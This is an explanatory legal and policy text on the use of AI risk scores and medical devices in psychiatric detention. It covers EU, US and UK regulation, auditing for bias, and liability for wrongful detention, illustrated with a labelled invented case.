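In 2017, US regulators approved Abilify MyCite, a version of the antipsychotic aripiprazole with a sensor in each tablet. Stomach fluid activates the sensor, a patch on the skin detects its signal, and a phone app records the dose. The patient can let a doctor or relative see the data. The regulators did not find that the product made patients more likely to take their medication, and its label warns against using it to track doses in real time or in an emergency.

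Consent to a sensor that records each dose is easiest to obtain from patients living at home under a community treatment order, but it is perhaps also least reliable there, because they may agree for fear that refusal would look like a plan to stop the drug. An order to take medication does not clearly authorise electronic proof of every dose, so a hospital that wants this proof should seek specific authority. A loose patch can produce the same gap in the signal as a missed tablet, so the clinician should speak to the patient before recalling them over a missing signal.

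#### Devices that adjust treatment

No psychiatric hospital is known to use a self-adjusting device on a patient who objects, but such devices exist. US regulators approved a brain stimulator in 2025 that adjusts itself for people with Parkinson's disease, and researchers have tried similar implants in a few volunteers with severe depression. Sedasys, the best-known example for sedation, could reduce or stop the sedative by itself when a patient's breathing weakened. US regulators approved it in 2013 for routine examinations of the gut, and its maker later withdrew it.

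If a device adjusted forced medication by itself, the authority for treatment would have to cover the most intensive treatment it could deliver, because the patient might receive it. A SOAD's certificate with a maximum dose could perhaps allow adjustments below that limit. In the US, a device that increased sedation to control a patient's behaviour would face the same objection as an automatic trigger. A sensible rule for forced treatment, drawn from Sedasys, is that the device may reduce a dose by itself, but a clinician who has seen the patient must approve every increase. Staff also need to be able to switch the device off at the bedside, and someone has to know when doing so would be dangerous.

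### How a sedation becomes proof of risk

The man with schizophrenia is now on a ward that combines a nurses' checklist with a prediction model. On Monday he paces, argues about using the phone and tells a nurse to leave him alone. The nurse marks four of the seven signs on the checklist, which puts him in the "high" category. He has not attacked or threatened anyone, but when he refuses a tablet, staff hold him down and inject a sedative.

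| When | What the record contains | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | "High risk. Sedated to prevent harm to others" | The hospital logs an incident |
| Tuesday | An incident and a sedating drug in the past 24 hours | The model's estimate rises |
| Friday | A second sedation, after a smaller argument | Nurses become warier of him |
| Third week | The psychiatrist's report: "twice required emergency sedation because of risk to others" | The report supports longer detention |
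| Next year | Two "violent incidents" that the tool predicted | The developer uses them to retrain the model |

The main steps of this invented case have real counterparts. In the Toronto study, 59% of patients with a high DASA score received unscheduled medication for agitation or aggression, compared with 14% of those with a low score. Moscovici and colleagues counted seclusion, mechanical restraint and chemical restraint as violent outcomes if staff gave harm to others as the reason. PRIME's inputs include past incidents and the types of medication a patient received in the previous 24 hours. When it runs, it also uses its prediction for one day as an input for the next, so a false alarm for Monday can influence Tuesday's score even if staff do not act on it.

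Moscovici and colleagues had a good reason for their method, because they wanted to capture violence that staff had not reported separately. They also point out that successful treatment can make a tool look worse than it is by preventing the violence it predicted. Both effects are real, and they distort the results in opposite directions.

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, five of whom would attack someone if not sedated. Staff sedate 20 of them, including one of the five, and the other four attack someone. If the hospital counts only attacks, 4% of the flags look correct. If it also counts every sedation as violence, 24% do. The true figure is 5%. Under the second method, the tool appears more accurate as staff sedate more people.

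#### Where a reviewer can intervene

In a US hospital, the first opportunity comes within an hour if the sedation counts as a restraint. The person who examines the patient face to face should ask what he did and record the answer without mentioning the score. The regulation already requires the record to describe his behaviour, any less restrictive measures that staff tried, and his response. From an entry such as "Paced and argued; no threat or attempt to strike", every later reader would know that the sedation was not evidence of violence. The hospital might also learn from it that the sedation was unlawful. Courts presume that a professional's decision to restrain someone is valid, as in *Youngberg*, but they need evidence that a professional made the decision.

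To stop the error at the next step, the incident form should have separate fields for what the patient did and what staff did to him, and should include "no violence occurred" as an option. If the form's only box is "violent incident", a conscientious nurse has to tick it to record the injection.

If staff forcibly sedate a patient on Monday, a clinician reviewing his AI risk score on Tuesday can ask for it to be calculated with and without the sedation. If he is rated "high risk" only when the sedation is included, the new score adds no evidence to the earlier one. A hospital whose supplier cannot run this comparison should tell staff to disregard the score for a period after any forced intervention.

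By the third week, the reviewer is the psychiatrist or the tribunal, and they should count assaults and threats separately from sedations. The courts in *Sell* did something similar. Sell told a nurse that he was in love with her, and he would not stop making such remarks. Doctors moved him to a locked cell and testified that he was a safety risk. A magistrate agreed that he was dangerous, but the district judge rejected that finding, noting that Sell had since returned to an open ward. The appeals court sided with the district judge after looking at what Sell had done, which amounted at most to "inappropriate familiarity and even infatuation". Harper's records, by contrast, described at least 20 serious assaults.

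The developer has a last opportunity before retraining to remove interventions from the definition of violence and keep them as a separate variable. Someone will have to read a sample of the original notes, because a code for "chemical restraint, harm to others" can refer to a broken jaw or an argument about a phone. The developer should leave out cases where the notes do not show what happened.

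## Regulating the product and auditing its use

The rules on examinations, hearings and forced treatment protect patients one at a time. But a developer can sell the same faulty score to fifty hospitals, and each tribunal will see only a few of the people affected. Product regulators can set conditions before the sale, and hospitals and inspectors can audit the score's use afterwards to look for patterns. Product law covers only parts of detention, so oversight depends heavily on these audits.

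### Classifying a tool in the European Union

A tool can be "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act either because it is a medical device or because the Act lists its use.

#### The medical-device route

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The maker's labels, instructions and advertising establish that purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must check it before sale. According to the compliance guide MedDeviceGuide, an AI device in those classes is automatically high-risk under the AI Act, while a class I device that its maker certifies without an independent body generally is not.

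A suicide score that helps psychiatrists plan treatment is probably a medical device. A ward violence score is harder to classify, because violence is not a disease and the maker can argue that the product is a staffing or safety tool. That argument is weaker if the maker also promises earlier treatment for agitated patients in its brochure, so an overseer should read the brochure as well as the contract.

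In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and Parliament decided against this in May 2026, and the adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), takes out only machinery. The position may change again. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit where device law already gives equal protection. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, says a separate revision of the device rules could make them the main framework for medical devices.

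#### The list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, but psychiatric detention is not among them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list is exhaustive. A regulator therefore cannot add detention by analogy, and the Commission would have to amend the list to include it.

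The Act's list of high-risk uses does include several that lead up to a detention. It covers software that classifies emergency calls, which would include a program that ranked the sister's call, and software that ranks patients in an emergency department. The draft guidelines also include a chatbot that assesses how urgent a mental health crisis is, even if it makes no diagnosis. The list also covers police tools that estimate a person's risk of offending and systems that recognise emotions such as anger from a person's face or body.

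Software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare is also high-risk. This includes a program that helps a public hospital refuse someone a bed, but may not include one that helps the hospital detain a patient. This entry concerns granting and withdrawing benefits, and few judges would call detention a benefit, although a lawyer could argue that compulsory care is also a healthcare service.

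The list also covers software that helps a judge interpret facts or apply the law. Under the draft, a court-appointed expert can count as acting for the judge, but an expert hired by one side cannot. A program for writing psychiatric reports could therefore be listed as high-risk if its maker intended it for the court's expert, but not if its maker intended it for the hospital's.

A developer cannot avoid the list by promising that a doctor will make the final decision, because human involvement has "no effect on the classification". The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people, as a personal risk score does. Note-taking software is more likely to be exempt. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that transcribes and summarises an interview about a benefits claim is exempt if the official was present and can check the summary. By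 that reasoning, the software that reversed the meaning of what the man said about his neighbours would be exempt even if psychiatric interviews were on the list, because a doctor was in the room.

| Tool | Medical device? | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks emergency calls | Usually not | Yes |
| Chatbot that ranks people in a mental health crisis | Only if it makes a clinical assessment | Yes, under the draft guidelines |
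| Suicide score for psychiatrists | Probably | No |
| Ward violence score | Depends on the purpose its maker states | No, unless police or prisons use it to predict offending |
| Bedroom camera that measures pulse | Probably | No, unless it also infers emotions |
| Software that drafts clinical notes | Usually not, if it only records | No |

A hospital can also take on the developer's duties by accident. The compliance company Secure Privacy points out that a deployer who repurposes a general AI system for a listed use becomes its legal provider. If a hospital turned a general chatbot into a crisis triage tool, the original developer would have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers will presumably specify this, so a hospital should check before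 it starts building.

#### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Some recent publications, including the article by Madeira and colleagues, still give August 2026, so a hospital should check the date on any compliance advice.

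A product already on the market when the rules start to apply to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly, even if only one unit had been sold by then. A private clinic could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and have none of the new duties. However, the 2030 deadline may well also apply to private hospitals that detain people. When discussing public benefits, the European Commission treats a private body as a public authority if it performs a public service with special legal powers, and detention is such a power.

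### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Before first using a high-risk AI system, some deployers will have to analyse in writing how it could harm people's rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies and to private bodies that provide public services, and its *Recital 96* gives healthcare as an example of such a service.

The duty is tied to the list of uses. It would cover the program that ranks the sister's call, but not a score that is high-risk only as a medical device, even if that score helps keep her brother on the ward. (If a triage tool is both a device and on the list, the safer course is to do the assessment.)

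A hospital that processes health data on a large scale normally needs a data-protection impact assessment anyway. The law firm Freshfields says a fundamental-rights impact assessment is broader and covers matters such as access to justice. Under the 2026 amendment, a hospital can refer to the data-protection document instead of repeating it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, an online summary, lists the required contents. The table adds invented answers for a call-ranking program, written so that an inspector could check them.

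| Required content | An answer that an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| How the deployer uses the system | "A nurse listens to every call ranked urgent and to one in ten of the rest" |
| Period and frequency of use | "All calls, day and night, until a review in June" |
| People it may affect | "Callers, the people they call about, and anyone who speaks little English" |
| Specific risks | "Nobody visits a person in danger; police go where a clinician was needed" |
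| Human oversight | "The nurse can re-rank any call and has ten minutes for each" |
| Measures if harm occurs | "The duty manager returns to ranking by hand within 15 minutes" |

The deployer must send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, but nobody has to approve them, so a hospital could meet the EU duty by carefully describing a bad system. Green's proposal for public approval is considerably stricter.

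### The United States

#### When software escapes device review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must

- not analyse medical images, or signals from sensors or laboratory tests;
- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's records;
- support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition;
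- let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A suicide-risk score that draws on medical records and shows a psychiatrist the reasons for its result might qualify for the exemption from FDA regulation. A bedroom camera that measures breathing would not, because it analyses a signal. A chatbot for patients does not qualify either, but the FDA regulates it only if its purpose is medical. As in Europe, the maker of a violence-risk score may argue that the score predicts conduct rather than disease.

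The FDA's 2022 guidance did not exempt risk scores for a specific condition from the device rules. The January 2026 version is more permissive. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency remains doubtful about software used for urgent decisions, because a clinician may have no time to review the reasons for a recommendation. A score used during an emergency hold is therefore more likely to need FDA review than one used to plan aftercare.

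The exemption depends on clinicians checking the software's reasons, a safeguard that often failed in the experiment on biased diagnoses. When the FDA clears a device, it reviews it for the maker's stated purpose, so clearance of a tool that "supports assessment" is not evidence that its output justifies detaining anyone.

#### The anti-discrimination rule

A federal rule on "patient care decision support tools" applies to providers that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital, and covers paper checklists as well as AI. Since May 2025, these providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

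The duty can apply to models like the one in Toronto even if race is not an input and housing or arrival with the police could stand in for it. A serious psychiatric diagnosis is usually a disability in US law, so a score that counts schizophrenia uses a protected characteristic as an input, and the hospital has to examine it. It is unclear what counts as "reasonable", and a small hospital may be able to satisfy the rule by asking the developer for test results. Courts have struck down other parts of the regulation that contains the rule, so a lawyer should confirm that this part still stands before relying on it.

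### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under rules from 2002. These rules leave much software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products. The government has been preparing reforms that would move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

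Equality law may be more useful to a patient's lawyer. Public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and in *Bridges* (2020) the Court of Appeal applied that duty to a police force's use of facial recognition software. The force had not checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not release its training data. The court accepted that the manufacturer might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that this did not discharge the force's duty. An NHS trust that buys a risk score is in much the same position.

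### What to audit

Madeira and colleagues assign local testing, monitoring and escalation to the deployer. This is sensible because only the hospital can see both the score and the patient's outcome. Each measure in the table can mislead an auditor who looks at it without the others.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Whether staff still disagree with the system, and about which patients | A low rate may mean accuracy or deference |
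| Detention rates by group | Whether a gap widened after the system arrived | The gap may be older than the system |
| Time to release | Holds that the next clinician thought unnecessary | A shortage of beds also shortens stays |
| Outcomes after release | Deaths, self-harm, arrests, and lost jobs or homes | Hospital records omit people who go elsewhere |
| Complaints | Mistakes that only the patient could notice | People who never heard of the score cannot complain about it |

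Hospitals in England already detain Black people at more than three times the rate for white people, so a racial gap in this year's detention rates is not enough to show that new software caused it. A hospital should compare the gap with earlier years and, if possible, with a similar hospital that does not use the software. It should also count everyone the software scored, including people who were sent home after it screened them out.

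#### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its violence score wrongly flags 8% of one group and 4% of another. Only people who did not become violent can be false positives, so only they count. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it is real. The brackets in the middle measure how much each rate would vary by chance. Detecting a smaller gap requires more people. To detect the difference between the Toronto model's rates for Black and White patients, 6.9% and 4.0%, an audit would need about 960 patients in each group.

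If a ward admits 200 different people a year, of whom 9% become violent and 15% belong to the smaller group, about 27 people a year will be in the smaller group and have no violent incident. The ward would need 20 years to reach 550. Because its larger group has more people, that group's rate can be estimated more precisely, so about 390 people in the smaller group would be enough, but that would still take over 14 years. Counting each daily score separately would not solve the problem, because thirty scores for one patient provide less information than scores for thirty different patients.

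If a ward compared two groups of 100 people, a statistical test would miss a true difference of 8% versus 4% nearly four times out of five. A result of "no significant difference" from such a small audit is almost worthless as reassurance, so an inspector should ask how large a difference the audit could have detected.

Hospitals that use the same version of a product can pool their results. The EU's 2026 amendment lets deployers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias when this is strictly necessary, but does not oblige them to do so. A hospital that relies on this permission must not give other parties access to the data. Each hospital can instead count its own false positives by group and share the totals, if they are large enough that nobody can identify a patient from them.

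#### A rule for switching it off

The hospital's suspension rule, set before launch, should name the manager who can switch the system off at night. Some events justify doing so the same day, such as a score based on another patient's records or a change to the model that the developer did not announce. Staff need to have practised working without the score, or the manager will hesitate to suspend the system.

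A small hospital may never have enough data to show bias with statistical significance, so its rule for bias should not require it. The hospital can instead require evidence that the score does not treat groups too differently. If pooled results after 12 months cannot rule out a false positive rate twice as high in one group as in another, staff stop using the score in detention decisions, though they might keep it for offering voluntary help. This rule will sometimes remove a fair tool for lack of data, which is a loss if the tool was helping, but that is better than detaining people on a score that nobody could show was fair.

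### Who inspects from outside

In England, the Care Quality Commission monitors the use of the Mental Health Act. Its reviewers visit wards, talk to detained patients in private and read records. Healthcare Inspectorate Wales does the same in Wales. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture can visit any place of detention, including psychiatric hospitals, in the Council of Europe's member states, though it normally publishes a report only with the government's consent.

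Every US state has a protection and advocacy agency, which federal law empowers to investigate abuse and neglect of people with mental illness, enter facilities and, in many circumstances, obtain records. These agencies are probably the most useful outside inspectors for an American patient, because they can sue over what they find. Inspectors for Medicare also check compliance with the restraint rules.

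Most of these bodies know far more about wards than about software, and their powers over a hospital do not necessarily extend to its supplier. The amended AI Act partly addresses this by letting equality bodies and others that enforce fundamental rights ask the AI product authority for documents that exist under the Act. The authority must obtain them from the developer or hospital where necessary. There may be few such documents for a score that is neither on the list nor a high-risk device.

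Poor statistics limit all of these forms of oversight. According to *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment*, some US states do not track complete data on detention, and Lee and Cohen obtained figures from only half the states. Of the 22 states with at least six years of figures, 15 had a net increase in involuntary hospitalisation. If detentions rose at a hospital after it bought a risk score, an inspector would therefore struggle to separate the software's effect from the general trend. California's auditor found that many counties could not get data from community hospitals, and that only 9% of patients with five or more short holds were enrolled in the intensive outpatient programmes meant for such patients.

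Routine detention statistics also do not record whether staff used software in the decision. Two extra fields on the detention form, for the name and version of any system whose output staff saw, would let an inspector compare detentions with and without such output. They would also make it possible to find the people affected when a version turns out to be faulty.

### Finding and re-examining people after a fault

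Suppose a hospital learns that version 3 of its violence score counted every police contact as a warning sign, even when the patient had called the police to report a burglary. The hospital used version 3 from March to June. Some patients are still detained, and others have gone home with "high risk" in their records.

The hospital has to search for affected patients itself, because patients rarely know which version of the software scored them. In Massachusetts, after the state chemist Annie Dookhan admitted falsifying drug tests, thousands of defendants received notices about their cases, but few responded. In 2017 the state's highest court refused to dismiss every case at once and told prosecutors to identify the convictions they could still defend with other evidence. Prosecutors dropped more than 21,000 cases. A hospital should likewise have to justify each continuing detention without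 the faulty score.

1. Preserve the evidence. Stop using the version, but keep the software, its settings, the logs and the original inputs. Ask the developer in writing to do the same.
2. Define the fault. Establish which versions, sites and dates it affected, and whether staff used a different threshold at night.
3. List everyone the version scored, including those below the threshold. Trace copies of the scores in letters, court reports and other hospitals' records.
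4. Recalculate each score from the information available on the original date, because later entries could hide the effect of the fault. If no reliable version exists, treat everyone the old one flagged as affected.
5. Set the order by danger and loss of liberty. Contact people whom the fault wrongly screened out, since some may need urgent help. At the same time, begin with patients who are still detained or receiving forced medication, then go on to those under orders in the community and those already released.
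6. Arrange a new examination by a clinician who took no part in the original decision and has not seen the old score. The clinician should decide whether the patient meets the legal test today. A separate reviewer should decide whether the hospital would have detained the patient at the time without the error.
7. Tell every affected patient, and their lawyer if they have one, what went wrong and how to challenge the result. This includes people who have gone home. In England, the hospital managers can discharge a patient immediately, and the Health Secretary can refer a case to the tribunal at any time. In the US, the patient may need a court review.
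8. Correct the records and notify everyone who received the score. Report the fault to the developer and the product regulator, so that other hospitals with version 3 can begin their own search.

A lower score should not lead to automatic release, because a patient may still meet the legal test on other evidence, as some of the 30 men committed in Virginia may have done. The inquiry should continue even if the score is unchanged, because a doctor may have read "police contact" in the software's explanation and given it weight in her own judgment, which recalculating the score would not reveal.

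## Determining who is liable for a wrongful detention or treatment

A person who is wrongly detained may lose days of freedom or a job, and correcting their record does not compensate them. Someone may be liable for those losses, but software makes it harder to determine who, because some of the people who contributed to the detention never met the patient.

Suppose the man with schizophrenia is back on his medication and goes to an emergency department one night because he cannot sleep. When the hospital recently merged two sets of records, its staff attached another patient's assault to his file. The developer's import program could have compared dates of birth but did not. His violence score rises from 4 to 8, above the hospital's threshold of 7. The psychiatrist on duty sees the word "high" without the reason for it, talks to him for four minutes and signs the form.

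The hospital holds him for 72 hours. A colleague then notices the mistake, finds no grounds for keeping him and releases him. By then he has lost his job. He is angry and afraid of hospitals, but no doctor diagnoses a new illness.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Madeira and colleagues use "responsibility" for people's duties and their part in causing harm, "accountability" for how they must answer for those duties, and "liability" for the legal consequences. In this case, the records staff, the developer, the managers who planned the rota and the psychiatrist share responsibility. The hospital is accountable to its inspectors, and the psychiatrist to her licensing body. Several of these parties may be liable, or none of them.

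People can owe an explanation even when they did nothing wrong. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, discusses a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver should still apologise to the family and explain what happened, because he had a duty to avoid hitting people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected to be there owes no explanation, because they had no such duty.

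Doctors have a duty not to detain people needlessly, so they bear some responsibility when it happens, even without negligence. A hospital that says nothing to a wrongly detained patient because its lawyers think nobody was negligent is confusing accountability with liability. In England, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, so the hospital has little legal reason to withhold one.

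### Whether anyone is responsible

Some philosophers argue that AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made the original argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
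3. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, so society would have to face the gap in responsibility. One of his examples was a lung cancer diagnosis program designed to risk false alarms rather than miss a tumour. The programmer's choice was sensible, even though each false alarm could do serious harm.

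The premise about learning machines does not fit most risk scores, because developers usually stop training a model before hospitals use it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) applies the argument to models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, which describes more of the products that hospitals buy. But in the invented case the model worked as designed. The error was in the patient's file, where a clerk or the psychiatrist could have found it.

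Matthias also considered having an expert check each diagnosis. He rejected this because the cancer program was meant for places without an expert. Detention law requires an expert, so his reason for rejecting the check does not apply to detention.

The premise about knowledge and control has a more general weakness. *Instrumental Robots* (2020), a philosophy article, compares AI to a police dog. The handler cannot predict every bite but chose to use an animal that might bite, and is responsible for taking an unreasonable risk. The hospital likewise chose to buy the score, set the threshold, hide the reasons from its doctors and let them rely on it. It could have estimated how many patients' scores would be wrong, even without knowing which ones. If one flag in five is right, a hospital that acts on 100 flags should expect about 80 mistakes.

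Lang and colleagues reply that causing harm does not by itself make someone morally responsible, especially when many people contributed. They describe a radiologist who thinks a tumour is malignant but defers to a program that is usually more accurate than he is. The program is wrong, and the patient dies. Putting all the blame on the radiologist seems harsh, because he had good reason to defer. Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals and developers each voluntarily accept part of the responsibility, even for harm that was not strictly their fault.

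This is a reasonable answer for cases where everyone took proper care. *Instrumental Robots* would call those cases accidents, for which nobody is responsible, but that word fits poorly when a hospital deliberately detained someone, knowing that a predictable share of such detentions would be needless. If the public benefits from the justified detentions, it is fair to use public money to compensate people for the needless ones, whether or not anyone was to blame.

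### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained. The operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a filter.

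The psychiatrist who signed after four minutes could easily end up in the same position, because her signature is on the form and the people who merged the records and planned the rota do not appear in the patient's file. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) treats this as a liability gap too, because the wrong person may be held liable.

The crumple zone is not a complete defence, though. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, and the psychiatrist could have asked the man about the assault. A fair inquiry would compare what each person could have prevented with the share of blame they received. Most of the blame belongs to the hospital if she had 12 patients waiting and no way to see the score's inputs, but she bears much more of it if she had an hour free and chose not to use it.

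### Claims in the United States

A patient cannot sue the software because it has no legal personality. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the natural defendants are the companies and institutions behind it. In a detention case, they also include the clinician who signed the order and, sometimes, the state.

#### False imprisonment

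False imprisonment means intentionally confining someone without legal authority. A claim for it suits this patient well because the confinement is itself the harm, so he doesn't have to prove any other injury.

It would be difficult to show that the hospital had no authority. Emergency-hold laws generally let a clinician act on a reasonable belief that the patient is dangerous, even if the belief is wrong. The dispute would therefore be about whether a high score and four minutes of conversation gave the psychiatrist reasonable grounds. If the man was calm, said he was taking his medication and denied any assault, they probably did not. In New York, a hold that follows the statute is protected unless the doctors committed malpractice, so he would have to prove malpractice as well.

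The claim would almost certainly fail against the developer, which did not detain anyone. Supplying information that leads someone else to detain a person is not normally enough to create liability.

#### Malpractice and negligence

To prove malpractice, the man must show that the psychiatrist fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this harmed him. He would usually need an expert witness to support both points. Madeira and colleagues propose a standard of checking an AI output against the patient, which they call "justified integration". It is not settled law, but an expert could use it to explain what the psychiatrist failed to do.

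He also has to prove that a proper examination would have changed the outcome. The colleague's decision to release him supports this, although the hospital will point out that he may have been more disturbed three days earlier.

A claim against the hospital may be stronger. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and the hospital was arguably negligent itself when it merged the records badly and never tested the score. If the psychiatrist was an independent contractor, as many doctors in American hospitals are, the hospital may deny liability for what she did in those four minutes, but not for its own mistakes.

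The developer can argue that the hospital supplied the wrong data and that a trained doctor stood between its product and the patient. Courts also disagree about whether software is a "product". In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. But product liability usually requires physical injury or property damage, and this man suffered neither.

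#### Good-faith immunity

Many states protect people from liability when they detain patients in good faith, on the theory that fear of lawsuits would otherwise stop them from acting in an emergency. The outcome of a case can depend on the wording of that protection.

| State | Protection for people who detain a patient | Likely effect on this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Good-faith compliance with the law, but not negligence | The claim survives if four minutes was negligent |
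| California | Detention in accordance with the law | The claim survives if she lacked proper grounds |
| Pennsylvania | Everything short of wilful misconduct or gross negligence | The claim probably fails, unless a court finds four minutes grossly negligent |

These laws mainly protect the people who take part in the decision. A developer would have difficulty relying on them, but would have little need to if the patient has no injury that product law recognises. In Pennsylvania, the patient might therefore receive no compensation from anyone, even though everyone agrees that the hospital should not have held him.

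#### Civil-rights claims

Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting under state authority. The leading case on hospital admission is *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990). Someone found Darrell Burch wandering along a Florida highway, injured and disoriented, and took him for treatment. He apparently believed he was in heaven. Staff had him sign voluntary admission forms, and he spent about five months in a state hospital without a hearing.

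Florida's lawyers relied on earlier decisions that a state does not breach due process through an employee's "random and unauthorized" act if the victim can sue afterwards. The Supreme Court rejected this argument five to four. It reasoned that the state had given staff the power to admit patients, could foresee that some people asking for admission would be too ill to consent, and could have provided a check before admitting them.

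A patient's lawyer could make a similar argument about software. A hospital can foresee that records will sometimes be wrong and that a score based on them will repeat the error, and it knows the time to check is before the doctor signs. However, the Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that mere negligence does not violate due process, so a clerk's mistake in merging two files is not enough by itself. The man would have a better case if the hospital had known about such errors and provided no check, or if the psychiatrist had used no professional judgment.

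He also has to show that the defendant was acting for the state. Most federal appeals courts have held that a private hospital does not act for the state, even when it uses a power that a state statute created. The same four-minute signature can therefore lead to a civil-rights claim in a public hospital but only a tort claim in a private one. In *McGugan v. Aldana-Bernier* (2014), for example, a New York woman could not bring a civil-rights claim of this kind against private medical staff who had forcibly medicated and hospitalised her. But in *Jensen v. Lane County* (2000), another appeals court held that a private psychiatrist working under contract for a county was acting for the state.

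When a state runs the hospital, the state itself cannot be sued for damages under Section 1983, and its employees have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they broke clearly established law. Courts have decided almost no cases on risk scores, so that defence will often succeed. A county or city hospital does not have this immunity, but it is liable only for its own policies and customs, not for every employee's mistake. A written rule to hold everyone who scores 7 or more would be such a policy, so a county that tells its doctors to follow the score is easier to sue than one that leaves the decision to them.

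### Claims in England and under the European Convention

In England, the nearest equivalent to this hold is an emergency admission, which also lasts up to 72 hours and requires an application and one doctor's recommendation. Under section 139 of the Mental Health Act 1983, people who act under the Act are liable only if they acted in bad faith or without reasonable care. The section also requires a claimant to get the High Court's permission to sue them, but neither restriction protects an NHS trust.

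Article 5(5) of the European Convention on Human Rights can override this protection. It gives everyone detained in breach of Article 5 "an enforceable right to compensation", whether or not anyone was at fault. In *TTM v London Borough of Hackney* (2011), an AMHP applied to detain a man, reasonably but mistakenly believing that his nearest relative no longer objected. The hospital was protected because the papers looked valid. The Court of Appeal held the council liable for the AMHP's mistake and interpreted section 139 so that the man could be compensated without proving carelessness.

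Article 5(5) would help the man in the invented case only if his detention was unlawful, and a mistaken detention can be lawful. If the psychiatrist honestly formed her own opinion after examining him, the false record might not be enough to make the detention unlawful. His better argument is that she signed off on a score without forming a medical opinion of her own. That would breach the requirement for objective medical expertise, although the European Court allows more leeway in an emergency. If he wins but would have been lawfully detained anyway, an English court may award him only nominal damages for false imprisonment.

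European governments cannot avoid responsibility as easily as US states when the hospital is private. In *Storck v. Germany* (2005), a father had placed his daughter in a private clinic, where she spent nearly two years without her consent or a court's authorisation. When she escaped, the police brought her back. The European Court found Germany responsible, partly because a state must protect people from unlawful detention by private parties, and awarded her €75,000.

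### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and cloud-based programs. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers dispute how far that covers stand-alone software. A patient's lawyer therefore needs to know when the hospital's version first went on sale.

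A hospital can be a manufacturer too, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The directive can also cover products made for a publicly funded service, so a public hospital that trains its own model to predict violence could be liable in the same way as a company.

#### Why lost liberty does not count

The directive compensates "only" for three types of damage:

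- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property;
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

The directive does not list lost liberty among the kinds of damage it covers. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination should not by themselves create liability either. The man was detained for three days and lost his job, but he has no claim under the directive because he has no recognised injury. The corruption of his medical record does not count because the hospital uses the record professionally.

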